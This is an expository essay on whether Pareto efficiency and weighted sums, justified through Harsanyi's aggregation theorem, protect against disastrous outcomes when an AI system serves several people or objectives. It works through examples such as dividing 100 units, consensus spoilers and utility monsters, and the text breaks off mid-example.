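# Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Sums as Safety Properties in AI Reward Design

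## Several objectives, one decision: the terms of the question

Reward design means choosing the score that an AI system will maximise. Often one score is not enough. A household robot may have two owners who want different things from it, and a chatbot's answers should be correct, safe and preferably short. The designer then has several scores, but the system can only do one thing at a time, so some rule has to turn the scores into a decision.

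Economists worked on this problem well before computer scientists did. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) described the central question of social choice theory as how anyone can reach a coherent judgement about a whole society when its members have different preferences and predicaments. AI researchers have borrowed two ideas from that literature. Pareto efficiency, named after Vilfredo Pareto, means that no one's score can rise without another's falling. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. Each sounds like a safeguard, since an efficient system misses no chance to help someone without harming anyone else, and a sum with positive weights counts everyone's score. The safety question is whether either of them keeps a system away from outcomes that most people would call disastrous, such as one person taking everything, or one goal near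 its maximum while the rest collapse.

Training on several rewards is common in 2026. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) describes language model developers who pair a correctness check with a score for format, length or style. They merge the two with a weighted sum, with constraints, or by rescaling each reward before adding.

### People and components of value

An objective is anything on which the system receives a score. It can be one person's utility, or one component of what a single person or designer cares about. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) describe both forms in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of systems that learn by trial and error from a list of rewards instead of a single number. Such a system can have one objective per stakeholder or one per value, such as personal freedom, social harmony or environmental impact. They also sketch a mixture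 in which each stakeholder trades off a shared list of values in their own way and a further rule combines the stakeholders' preferences, but they knew of no existing system of this kind.

An AI system can represent both people's preferences and components of value as a list of numbers, and a theorem about the first can formally be applied to the second. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) states John Harsanyi's theorem on weighted sums for preferences that may belong to several people or to one individual's competing interests. The theorem holds for whatever meets its premises, but a premise can be plausible for people and false for components of value.

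One possible premise is that two gambles that are equally good on every objective are equally good overall. Suppose a medical chatbot has two objectives, correctness and readability, and can choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives the patient an answer that is both correct and readable, and tails gives one that is neither. In the second, heads gives a correct but unreadable answer, and tails gives a readable but wrong one. Each toss gives a one-half chance of correctness and a one-half chance of readability, so the premise ranks them equally. But the patient needs an answer that is both, which the first toss gives her half the time and the second never does, so a sensible designer would reject the premise here. The premise is much more plausible if the two objectives are replaced by two people, Alice and Bob. Each has an even chance of a good result under either toss, so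 neither has a personal reason to mind which one the robot picks, though someone who cares how unequal the results turn out may still object.

Engineers have debated a similar transfer, from voting to design. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining voters' rankings into one collective ranking meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. An engineer who ranks car bodies by several criteria seems to face the same problem, with criteria in place of voters. Gaertner (2018) reviews the dispute in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*. Maarten Franssen holds that the two problems have an identical structure and that the theorem applies directly. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson disagree. They argue that for nearly every engineering criterion, less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better, and that this keeps the rankings orderly enough to escape Arrow's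 result.

Gaertner ranks four designs of increasing power by weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost. Each ranking is sensible on its own, but together they form a cycle, because two of the three criteria favour design *a* over *b*, two favour *b* over *d*, and two favour *d* over *a*. So the kind of problem Arrow identified in voting can also arise among criteria. It is less clear whether his conditions are as compelling for criteria as for voters. One of them forbids a dictator, a voter whose ranking always prevails. Few people would drop that condition for voters, but the philosopher Marcel Weber proposed dropping it for the choice between scientific theories, where he thought fruitfulness should prevail over the other criteria. A designer might likewise want safety to prevail over every other objective, in which case its dominance would be intended.

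### Utility and its arbitrary scale

When the objectives are people, the scores are usually utilities. Utility theory starts from a person's preferences over gambles, where a gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It assumes that these preferences satisfy four conditions. The person can compare any two gambles. If they prefer a first gamble to a second and the second to a third, they prefer the first to the third. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. Finally, no outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if preferences meet these conditions, a utility function can assign a number to each outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility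 is the average of the outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

The numbers record choices and do not measure pleasure. The preferences do not fix their zero or their unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls the function "unique up to positive affine transformation", which means that we can multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant to them without changing any preference. The table gives Alice's utilities for what her robot might do this afternoon. If the robot attempts dinner, it fails half the time, and then she gets nothing.

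| What the robot does | Utility *u* | Rescaled: 3*u* + 20 | Squared: *u*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Tidies the kitchen | 6 | 38 | 36 |
| Cooks dinner successfully | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Attempts dinner (even chance of success or nothing) | 5 | 35 | 50 |
| Better choice: tidy or attempt dinner? | Tidy | Tidy | Attempt dinner |

The first two columns of numbers describe the same preferences. Alice would rather have a tidy kitchen for certain than an even chance of dinner, by 6 to 5 in the first column and 38 to 35 in the second. Squaring the numbers keeps the three certain outcomes in the same order but reverses her choice between the tidy kitchen and the gamble, so the last column describes someone more willing to take risks. Pitis makes the general point that any increasing transformation preserves the order of the options, but only the affine ones preserve the rule that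 a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes.

Alice's 10 and Bob's 10 therefore cannot be compared directly. To say that dinner matters more to Alice than to Bob, one needs, in addition to their preferences, a judgement about how to compare people or a convention such as normalisation, which rescales everyone's scores to the same range. Components of value usually have natural units, such as tokens of text or the share of tests that a program passes, but these units do not determine how many tokens a passed test is worth.

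### Dividing 100 units

Suppose Alice and Bob are to divide 100 units of something. Each wants as much as possible, and neither cares what the other receives. For now, each person's score is the number of units they receive.

A Pareto improvement is a change that raises at least one objective and lowers none. If Alice has 60 units and Bob has 30, with ten unused, giving the spare units to either or both of them is a Pareto improvement. Once Alice has 60 and Bob has 40, no such change remains, because giving either person more means taking units from the other. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is available, and the Pareto front is the set of all efficient score combinations that the system can reach. Here the front contains every division that uses all 100 units, such as 60 to 40, 50 to 50 and 99 to 1, including the extremes of 100 to 0 and 0 to 100.

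A division of 50 to 49 is not Pareto efficient, since one unit goes to waste. A division of 100 to 0 is efficient even though it leaves Bob with nothing, but it is not a Pareto improvement on 50 to 49, because Bob would lose 49 units. Economists who refused to compare one person's gain with another's loss ran into this limit of the criterion long ago. Frontline's *Recognition of complexity leads to humane solutions* recounts that such an economist could not recommend taking a single rupee from a billionaire to help a starving woman.

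The same limit appears in current machine learning, where the object of choice is a policy, a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* that some efficient policies distribute rewards very unequally, which is a serious problem when the objectives are the utilities of social groups. They therefore use a stricter test, which sorts each outcome's scores from lowest to highest and takes running totals. It discards an outcome if another's running totals are never lower and at least once higher. A division of 100 to 0 has running totals of 0 and 100, while 50 to 50 has 50 and 100, so the test discards the first division, along with every other uneven one. But because this test compares the worse-off person's score with the better-off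 person's, it needs a common scale, which Pareto efficiency does not.

### Adding scores with weights

A weighted sum needs a common scale too, though the need is easier to miss. With scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and fixed weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the system picks the available option with the largest total

*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ.

If every weight is positive, the option with the largest weighted total must be efficient, because any available change that raised at least one score and lowered none would also raise the total. This argument fails if someone's score has a weight of zero, because the system can then pass up a change that would raise that person's score without lowering anyone else's.

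Vamplew and colleagues note that a weighted sum is attractive in practice because it turns a problem with many objectives into an ordinary one with a single reward, which standard methods can handle. They add that it may fail to capture the intended behaviour. One reason is that the weights both express how much each objective should count and convert one arbitrary unit into another. Suppose Bob gives the tidy kitchen a utility of 10 and dinner a utility of 3, and the robot can now cook without fail. With weights of one and Alice's original numbers, tidying wins by 16 to 13. With her rescaled numbers, dinner wins by 53 to 48, although neither owner's preferences have changed. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until somebody has fixed the scales. In an essay that argues for multi-objective methods in AI safety, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert list as an open difficulty the objective calibration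 problem of setting the numerical scales so that one value does not dominate the others.

Choosing the weighted sum means giving up other rules for combining objectives, such as maximin and lexicographic priority. Maximin picks the outcome in which the lowest-scoring objective scores highest. Lexicographic priority counts a lower-ranked objective only when the higher-ranked ones are tied or satisfied. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that no single standard reward, which depends only on the present situation and action, can reproduce either rule outside a few degenerate cases. For maximin, one such case is a task in which the same objective scores lowest whatever the system does, so the others never matter. Outside these cases, a designer who wants either rule cannot get it by tuning the weights.

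### Excluding, permitting and requiring a bad outcome

Smith and colleagues hope that several objectives will limit one another. A system that pursued human happiness by locking people in a comfortable cage would score badly on autonomy, so scoring it on both objectives would discourage it from building the cage. But its other scores might outweigh the low score for autonomy. A safety property is stronger, because it is a property of a system's behaviour that excludes a stated class of bad outcomes. For example, making a lift unable to move with its doors open excludes one kind of accident.

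A property excludes an outcome if no system that has the property can choose it. It permits the outcome if some systems with the property choose it and others do not, in which case something else, such as the weights or the training data, determines the choice. It requires the outcome if every system with the property must choose it. When a property permits a disaster, the designer needs another safeguard, though the property may still be worth having. When it requires the disaster, the designer has to give up the property or change the situation.

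Small details of a rule can greatly change how the 100 units are divided. Pareto efficiency excludes 50 to 49, which wastes a unit, but permits 100 to 0. A weighted sum with equal weights also permits 100 to 0 if each person's score is the number of units they get, because every full division then adds up to 100 and they all tie. Raising Alice's weight from 1 to 1.01 makes the sum require 100 to 0, because each unit then counts for slightly more if she gets it.

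Now suppose each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so that a person's score is the square root of the units received. Equal weights then require an even split. No pair of positive weights selects 100 to 0 any longer, because giving Bob a small first amount always raises his weighted score by more than it lowers Alice's. The split still depends on the weights. It is 80 to 20 when Alice's weight is twice Bob's, 90 to 10 when it is three times his, and about 99 to 1 when it is ten times his. As a safety property, maximizing the sum therefore ensures that Bob gets something, but it ensures that he gets at least ten units only if Alice's weight is no more than three times his.

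## A machine that serves several people: what Harsanyi's theorem proves

The usual argument for having a machine maximise a weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He was looking for a foundation for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick simply assumed that well-being should be added up. Harsanyi derived this from assumptions about how people and societies should choose between gambles.

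AI researchers put a machine in the place of society. The theorem then has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the four conditions of expected utility theory, so a utility function represents them.
2. The machine's preferences over the same gambles satisfy the four conditions too, so it has a utility function of its own.
3. Whenever every person is indifferent between two gambles, the machine is indifferent as well. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

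It follows that there are fixed numbers *c*₀ to *c*ₙ such that the machine's utility *U* for every outcome is

*U* = *c*₀ + *c*₁*u*₁ + *c*₂*u*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the people's utilities. The constant *c*₀ makes no difference to any choice, so the machine acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, notes that having a utility function in this sense is purely a matter of behaviour. The machine need not store anyone's utilities or have any concept of utility, as long as its choices fit the formula. The people and the machine must also agree on the probabilities, which they may not do if they hold different beliefs.

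### Why the utilities have to add up

Hänni gives a short geometric proof. To illustrate it, suppose a robot can serve cake to Alice, Bob, both or neither. Its designer likes to see them eat together, so the robot gets an extra point when both have cake.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has cake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Alice has cake | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Bob has cake | 0 | 1 | 1 |
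| Both have cake | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The robot's column is not a weighted sum of the other two. If cake for Alice alone and cake for Bob alone are each worth 1, a weighted sum would make cake for both worth 2. The proof shows that such a robot must break Pareto indifference somewhere.

1. Treat each column as a point in a space with one dimension per outcome. A gamble is a list of probabilities, one per outcome. To get someone's expected utility, multiply their column by the probabilities, entry by entry, and add up.
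2. Take Alice's column, Bob's column and a column of ones. Multiply each by any number you like and add the results. All the columns that you can make in this way form a flat sheet through the space, and the theorem's claim is that the robot's column lies on this sheet.
3. If it does not, draw the perpendicular from the sheet to the robot's column. Here the perpendicular is the list (¼, −¼, −¼, ¼). Multiplying it by Alice's column entry by entry and adding gives −¼ + ¼ = 0, and the same holds for Bob's column and for the column of ones.
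4. Start from a gamble that gives each of the four outcomes a probability of ¼, and add the perpendicular to these probabilities. The new gamble gives a one-half chance that neither has cake and a one-half chance that both do. (In general one adds a small multiple of the perpendicular, so that no probability falls below zero.)
5. Alice's expected utility is ½ under both gambles, and so is Bob's. Pareto indifference therefore requires the robot to be indifferent.
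6. But the robot's expected utility has risen from 1.25 to 1.5. The rise equals the squared length of the perpendicular, so it can only be zero if the perpendicular has no length, which means that the robot's column was on the sheet all along.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach the same result without geometry. The central step of their proof compares two coin tosses, one in which Alice and Bob win or lose together and one in which exactly one of them wins. Each person has an even chance of winning in both tosses, so the proof's Pareto condition makes the tosses equally good. The additive formula follows from this and the rules of probability. But a designer could sensibly value the two tosses differently if the objectives were a medical answer's correctness and its readability, so anyone who applies the theorem to components of value should check this step first.

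### Negative, zero and positive weights

Pareto indifference does not require the weights to be positive. Hänni's example is a machine whose utility is minus the sum of everyone's utilities. In the earlier household example, tidying the kitchen is worth 6 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and a successful dinner is worth 10 to Alice and 3 to Bob. If doing nothing is worth 0 to both, a robot that maximised minus the sum would assign −16 to tidying, −13 to dinner and 0 to doing nothing. It would do nothing, the option both owners like least, and still satisfy all three premises.

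Excluding this robot requires a stronger third premise. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, describes how the weights change with this premise.

| Condition on the machine | Weights |
|---|---|
| If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the machine is too | Any sign |
| If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, the machine does too | Zero or positive |
| As in the row above, and if at least one person also strictly prefers the gamble, the machine strictly prefers it (strong Pareto) | Positive |

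The proof for the middle row replaces the flat sheet with a wedge, which contains only the columns you can make by giving each person a weight of zero or more. If the machine's column lay outside the wedge, a flat wall could separate the two. Hänni shows that a small shift of probabilities at right angles to this wall would then lower the machine's expected utility without making anyone worse off, which the condition forbids. Strong Pareto also rules out zero weights, because a machine that gives someone zero weight can pass up Pareto improvements.

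The version of the theorem that assumes strong Pareto looks like a safety result, because efficiency and a say for everyone both appear to follow from a few consistency conditions.

### The case for building a machine this way

Alex Mennen argues for the weighted sum in *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Mennen assumes that every person and the AI satisfy expected utility theory, that the AI prefers one option to another whenever every person does, and that everyone strictly prefers the same option in at least one pair.

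Pareto indifference then follows. Suppose everyone is indifferent between *A* and *B* and prefers *C* to *D*. Everyone then prefers a mixture of *A* with a small chance of *C* to a mixture of *B* with the same small chance of *D*, so the AI must too, however small the chance. As the chance shrinks towards zero, the mixtures approach *A* and *B* themselves, so the AI cannot prefer *B* to *A*. The same argument with *A* and *B* exchanged shows that it cannot prefer *A* to *B* either.

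If an AI satisfies expected utility theory but does not maximise a weighted sum, it will in some possible choices pick an option that everyone it serves considers worse. Consider a robot that adds Alice's and Bob's utilities and then subtracts half of the gap between them, because its designer dislikes inequality. It can give each of them a certain 0.45, or it can toss a coin that gives the winner 1 and the loser 0. The certain option scores 0.9, while either result of the toss scores 0.5 after the deduction for inequality. So the robot chooses the certain option, although Alice and Bob would both prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5 rather than 0.45. Mennen concludes that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, which their utility functions already take into account.

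A designer could add a rule that the robot must do whatever everyone prefers. A commenter on the post grants that it would be hard to deny this is an improvement, but points out that the robot would then no longer satisfy expected utility theory.

Refusing to compare people's interests can also leave everyone worse off. A robot that will not weigh Alice's gain against Bob's loss has no basis for choosing between dinner, which Alice prefers, and tidying, which Bob prefers. If it therefore does nothing, both lose. A robot that does choose is trading off one person's interests against the other's at some rate, even if nobody wrote the rate down. Harsanyi's theorem implies that if the robot is also consistent about gambles, this rate must be the same in every choice.

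In the case of the coin toss, the argument from unanimity is weaker than it looks, because Alice and Bob's agreement ends when the coin lands and one of them has nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several philosophers and economists who accept the Pareto condition for certain outcomes but deny it for gambles, among them Wlodek Rabinowicz, Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. On their view, the robot may take into account that somebody is certain to lose. Another participant in the discussion under the post asked how likely the unanimous loss is and how large it would be. In the example, each person loses 0.05 in expected utility, and a designer might well accept that to avoid a result of 1 to 0. So the theorem gives a good reason for a weighted sum to people who accept ex ante Pareto, the rule that a gamble with higher expected utility for everyone is better. It gives people who reject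 that rule little reason to change their minds.

### A weight of one in a billion

Someone who accepts every premise still learns little about how the machine will treat people. Mennen's version permits a dictator, because a machine that serves only Alice satisfies all three of his assumptions. If everyone prefers one option to another, Alice does too, so the machine will also prefer it.

Strong Pareto excludes this machine but permits one that is almost the same. For example, Alice could have a weight of one and Bob a weight of one-billionth. Both weights are positive, so Bob formally has a say. But if the machine divides 100 units between them, Alice gets everything when each person's score is the number of units they receive. When the score is the square root of that number, Bob gets about a ten-quadrillionth of a unit. In the household, tidying gains Bob 7 and costs Alice 4, so the robot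 tidies only if Bob's weight is more than four sevenths of Alice's. With a weight of one-billionth, Bob decides only questions on which Alice is almost indifferent. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens the theorem's unequal weights to an election in which everyone votes but some votes count more.

One cannot detect such a machine from its weights alone, because a tiny weight may only compensate for the arbitrary units used to record Bob's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights or the units.

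Amartya Sen raised a related complaint against the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism. He wanted the weights to be independent of the preferences they combine. Mongin explains that Harsanyi's version finds weights for one fixed set of utility functions. If people's preferences changed, the premises would hold again, but possibly with different weights. Alice could count double on Monday and half on Tuesday because Bob's preferences had changed.

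Mongin answers this by considering a rule that must rank the options for every possible set of utility functions. He also requires that the rule's ranking of two options depend only on the utilities of those two options. The same weights, up to a common scale factor, then apply whatever people turn out to want. This is closer to the position of a designer who has to write the rule before knowing who will use the machine. However, one person's weight can still be as small as one in a billion.

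Equal weights require another premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If an outcome with Alice at a high level and Bob at a low one is exactly as good as the reverse, both people's utilities must enter the sum on the same scale and with the same weight. Harsanyi also appealed to an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone and would therefore care about the average. Both arguments require comparing Alice's well-being with Bob's, which cannot be done from their preferences alone. So the protection that people might hope to get from a weighted sum comes largely from the premise of equal treatment, which Harsanyi's aggregation theorem does not assume.

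### Someone who wants the exact opposite

Pareto conditions restrict a machine only where people agree, and one person can remove all agreement. Suppose Bob's preferences are the reverse of Alice's. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both, but tidying is worth 6 to Alice and −6 to Bob, and dinner is worth 10 to her and −10 to him. People discussing the theorem online have called someone like Bob a consensus spoiler.

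Every change that helps Alice now hurts Bob, so all three options are efficient. The weighted sum gives no more guidance, because it equals Alice's utility multiplied by the difference between the two weights. The robot cooks dinner if her weight is even slightly larger than his, does nothing if his is even slightly larger, and is indifferent between all the options if the weights are equal.

The effect also holds with more than two people. If a hundred people all prefer one policy to another, the worse policy is inefficient. But if a spoiler joins whose preferences are the reverse of just one person's, the worse policy becomes efficient too, and the machine will choose it if the spoiler's weight is large enough. The only Pareto improvements left are changes that help someone else and leave both the spoiler and the person he opposes exactly indifferent.

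An efficient machine need not give in to a spoiler. Efficiency requires it to prefer Pareto improvements but allows it to prefer other changes too. For example, stopping a would-be murderer is not a Pareto improvement, because it makes him worse off by his own preferences, but an efficient machine may still do it. A designer could also leave the spoiler out by giving him a weight of zero. But then somebody must decide whose preferences count, which neither strong Pareto nor the theorem determines.

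Mennen replies that exact opposites hardly exist, since even terrorists care a little about something other than thwarting everyone else. That may well be true of people, and it supports the premise that everyone shares at least one preference. But it doesn't do much for safety. If Bob opposes Alice on everything except that neither wants the house to burn down, efficiency can rule out burning it down, but nearly every other choice remains open.

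### Whether the sum measures welfare

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, but Sen objected that the numbers in it represent people's choices between gambles and may not rise in proportion to their well-being. People who cite the theorem in AI sometimes speak as if the machine would maximise total well-being, and the same objection applies to them.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the point with a choice between giving two people five units of well-being each and giving one person ten and the other none. Total well-being is ten either way. If utility is the square root of well-being, the even split has a total utility of about 4.5 and the uneven one about 3.2, so the machine chooses the even split. If utility is the square of well-being, the totals are 50 and 100, and the machine chooses to leave one person with nothing. In each case the machine maximises an equally weighted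 sum of utilities. Whether it spreads well-being or concentrates it depends on how utility relates to well-being, which in this framework is the same as the attitude to risk. If people would rather have a moderate amount for certain than gamble on double or nothing, the machine has a reason to favour those who are badly off.

The economist John Weymark clarified and endorsed a further part of Sen's criticism in 1991. As Mongin summarises it, a proper derivation of utilitarianism should let us formulate each person's utilities independently. Harsanyi's utilities are derived from preferences over gambles, so calling their sum "total welfare" assumes a link between those utilities and welfare that still has to be defended.

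The main replies defend the link or make it true by definition. The philosopher John Broome suggests that if well-being has no clear quantities, we may use people's attitudes to gambles to define them. Hilary Greaves suggests that nothing yet settles which of several possible definitions of the amount of well-being is right, and that choosing the one based on gambles is a plausible way to settle it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk repeat her comparison with boxes in a warehouse. We can tell which box is bigger by checking which fits through the door, but "twice the size" could refer to side length, face area or volume until we choose one.

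The difficulty with this reply is that people also use other definitions. In health economics, researchers may ask how many years in a given state of health are worth one year in a good state. A patient might say two, which puts the state halfway between good and neutral. But the same patient might prefer that state for certain to an even chance of the good state or the neutral one, which puts it above halfway on the scale based on gambles. A machine that adds up one set of numbers would sometimes choose differently from one that adds up the other.

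Sen's objection doesn't affect the theorem for a designer who only wants to satisfy preferences. But a designer who wants to promote welfare has to choose a measure of welfare first, then ask whether the Pareto condition, which is stated in terms of preferences, is still the right one.

### A fair coin

In 1967 Peter Diamond attacked a different premise, independence, which is the condition that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble leaves their order unchanged. Suppose Alice and Bob both need a medicine, there is one dose, and it would be equally good for either to have it. Many people think the robot should toss a fair coin rather than hand the dose to Alice. But in expected utility theory the toss is worth the average of its two outcomes. Since those are equally good, the toss is worth the same as handing the dose to Alice, and the robot has no reason to toss.

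A commenter on Mennen's post gives a case with higher stakes. One agent gets a utility of 1 if at least 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, the other gets 1 if at least 90% becomes staples, and each gets 0 otherwise. Without an AI to arbitrate, they will fight, and each has a 30% chance of winning. If the AI simply picks paperclips, the agent who wants staples drops from an expected utility of 0.3 to 0 and would do better to fight. An even lottery between the two outcomes gives each agent 0.5. An AI that must leave neither agent worse off than the fight would therefore have to prefer the lottery to either of its possible results, which no machine that satisfies expected utility theory can do.

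Defenders of independence can reply that the descriptions of the outcomes leave out too much. "Alice gets the dose after a fair toss" and "Alice gets the dose because the robot favoured her" are different outcomes, and if people care about the difference, their utilities for the two will differ. The robot can then prefer the toss without breaking any rule. This reply works if the fairness matters to Alice or Bob. If it matters only to the designer, adding it to the robot's utility function violates Pareto indifference. The reply also risks making independence empty, because almost any pattern of choice becomes consistent if we may describe outcomes finely enough.

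Another defence concerns what the robot does after the coin lands. If it strictly prefers tossing the coin to giving Alice the dose, and the coin comes up for Alice, it seems to face the same choice as before and should toss again. It can stop only if it counts the earlier toss as relevant, which again requires the finer description of outcomes.

The online discussion also suggests a practical compromise, in which the agents toss a coin to decide which weighted sum the AI will maximise from then on. Each would have the chance they agreed on, and the AI would satisfy expected utility theory. The critic who raised the paperclip case replied that the agents would then be choosing the fair mixture themselves, while the AI would not embody their shared preference for it. He is right, though the coin might still be worth having as an external safeguard. A robot maximising a weighted sum can toss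 a coin only when the options tie exactly. If Alice's weight is even slightly larger than Bob's, the robot gives her the dose every time.

### Preferences with gaps

Expected utility theory also assumes that people can compare any two options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt this. One of their examples is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference between the options without finding them equally good, since a small improvement to one wouldn't make her prefer it. If she has no complete ranking, she has no utility function for the machine to include in its sum.

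The standard defence of complete preferences is that people with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Suppose someone has option *A* and prefers it to a slightly worse version of *A*, but cannot compare either with *B*. She might swap *A* for *B*, and later swap *B* for the worse version of *A*. Neither trade goes against her preferences, yet she ends up worse off than when she began. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, that she can protect herself by never accepting an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up *A*, she will refuse its worse version. So the threat of exploitation does not show that a rational person, or a machine, must be able to rank everything.

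People may still have coherent underlying preferences that their choices reflect imperfectly, as a commenter on Mennen's post says. CEV's extrapolation is meant to recover something like these preferences, but this assumes that reflection would fill the gaps in what people currently prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that a machine that fills those gaps too early will steer people towards one career or form of society before they have formed a view.

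They also object to using aggregate preferences as a target for AI. The theorem applies most naturally to preferences about one's own welfare, and Hänni too sees reasons to accept the Pareto premise only for those. Developers may be collecting preferences of another kind. For example, most users might say that they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers could fairly measure their immediate enjoyment but would be a poor guide to what they would think right, all things considered, after hearing from copyright holders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that no machine could compute the best policy for all of humanity's preferences, and that no company or government would have the incentive to build one that tried to do so impartially.

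They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their roles, negotiated by the people affected. Such standards can include a veto or a limit on harm, which protects a person regardless of the weight assigned to them. This is an important safety advantage over a sum. If people fail to agree, they suggest, designers could use the norms that people would hypothetically agree on, but this brings back some of the guesswork of extrapolating preferences. The agreed limits will also often leave a machine with several permitted actions. If its choices among them are consistent and respect unanimous preferences, Harsanyi's argument applies again within those limits.

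### Choices that affect who exists

Mennen's argument assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. He points out that if the population could change, people and possibly the AI would have an incentive to create, destroy or modify people to get the sum they wanted. A machine that allocates medical resources or makes long-term plans may affect who exists even if no one intends to manipulate the sum.

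Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that no complete ranking of outcomes is acceptable for choices like these. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, the simplest of which combines four conditions:

- Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
- Making everyone in a population better off and adding extra people with lives worth living does not make things worse.
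- For any group of well-off people there is some larger group of badly-off people such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to have the same welfare, at any chosen level in between.
- If two equal populations have the same size and everyone in one is better off, that one is better.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but together they contradict each other. Suppose we start with the very happy population from the first condition, make its members slightly happier, and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. By the second condition, the new population is no worse than the original. We then give everyone the same welfare, still very low but above that of the added people. By the third condition, this is at least as good if the added group is large enough. Finally, we raise everyone's welfare by a tiny amount, which is strictly better by the fourth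 condition. The resulting vast population, with lives barely worth living, is therefore better than the original happy one, which the first condition rules out.

This suggests that a designer cannot extend Harsanyi's weighted sum to new populations without giving up some widely shared conviction, though his theorem still holds for a fixed group of people. A sum of welfare, for instance, violates the first condition, because enough lives barely worth living will outweigh any happy population. Combining total and average welfare at a fixed exchange rate does not help much either. Eckersley observes that a rate that seems sensible for today's population could make the average practically irrelevant if technology allowed a much larger population.

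Some philosophers respond by accepting one of the unwelcome conclusions. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so deeply about it. He would rather the machine be uncertain, either by leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked or by giving each possible ranking a probability. Neither approach fully satisfies all the conditions. If the machine leaves pairs unranked, it must leave open at least two of the comparisons in the circle. If it uses probabilities, every complete ranking it considers breaks at least one of the four conditions. The four probabilities of a violation therefore add up to at least 100%, so the largest is at least 25%.

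A machine of this kind also needs a rule for cases where its ranking gives no answer. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option, and Eckersley concedes that none of these is ideal. Asking a person at least puts a check on the machine that no choice of weights provides, but only if someone is available and has a better idea of what to do.

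## A utility monster among the people served

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, so a machine that maximises a weighted sum might still sacrifice most of the people it serves to one of them. Robert Nozick illustrates this danger in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, with "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from every sacrifice by others than those others lose. Because each sacrifice raises the total, utilitarianism then seems to require everyone else to give up everything, which Nozick considered unacceptable.

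He was discussing the view that we may never sacrifice a person for the benefit of others, but may sacrifice an animal whenever the total benefit exceeds its loss. If people always gained more than the animals lost, they would be "utility devourers", and under this view they could sacrifice nearly every animal. So an ordinary creature can be a utility monster if it gains more from each unit of a resource than the others do.

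Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), replied that nobody could be such a monster to the whole human race. He asks us to picture several billion people on starvation rations while one being consumes everything else. A small fraction of its resources would relieve a great deal of misery, so this arrangement can produce the highest total utility only if the monster's life is millions of times as good as any life we know. Parfit thinks we cannot imagine such a life even dimly. Utilitarians might say that if we could, the monster would seem like a god, and we might start to doubt our right to equality with it. He calls Nozick's monster a deep impossibility, meaning it would require a major change in the laws of nature. But he does not dismiss the example, because he thinks even deeply impossible cases partly test a moral principle.

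This reply is less reassuring when a machine adds up the numbers. The machine uses whatever numbers it has, and one party's numbers can be huge because of a mistake, a lie or an arbitrary choice of unit, even if no one leads a god-like life.

### Ten parties and 100 units

Suppose a machine has to divide 100 units of a resource among ten parties. For nine of them, each party's utility is the square root of the number of units it receives. For the tenth, utility is five times the number of units. The machine maximises the unweighted sum of the ten utilities.

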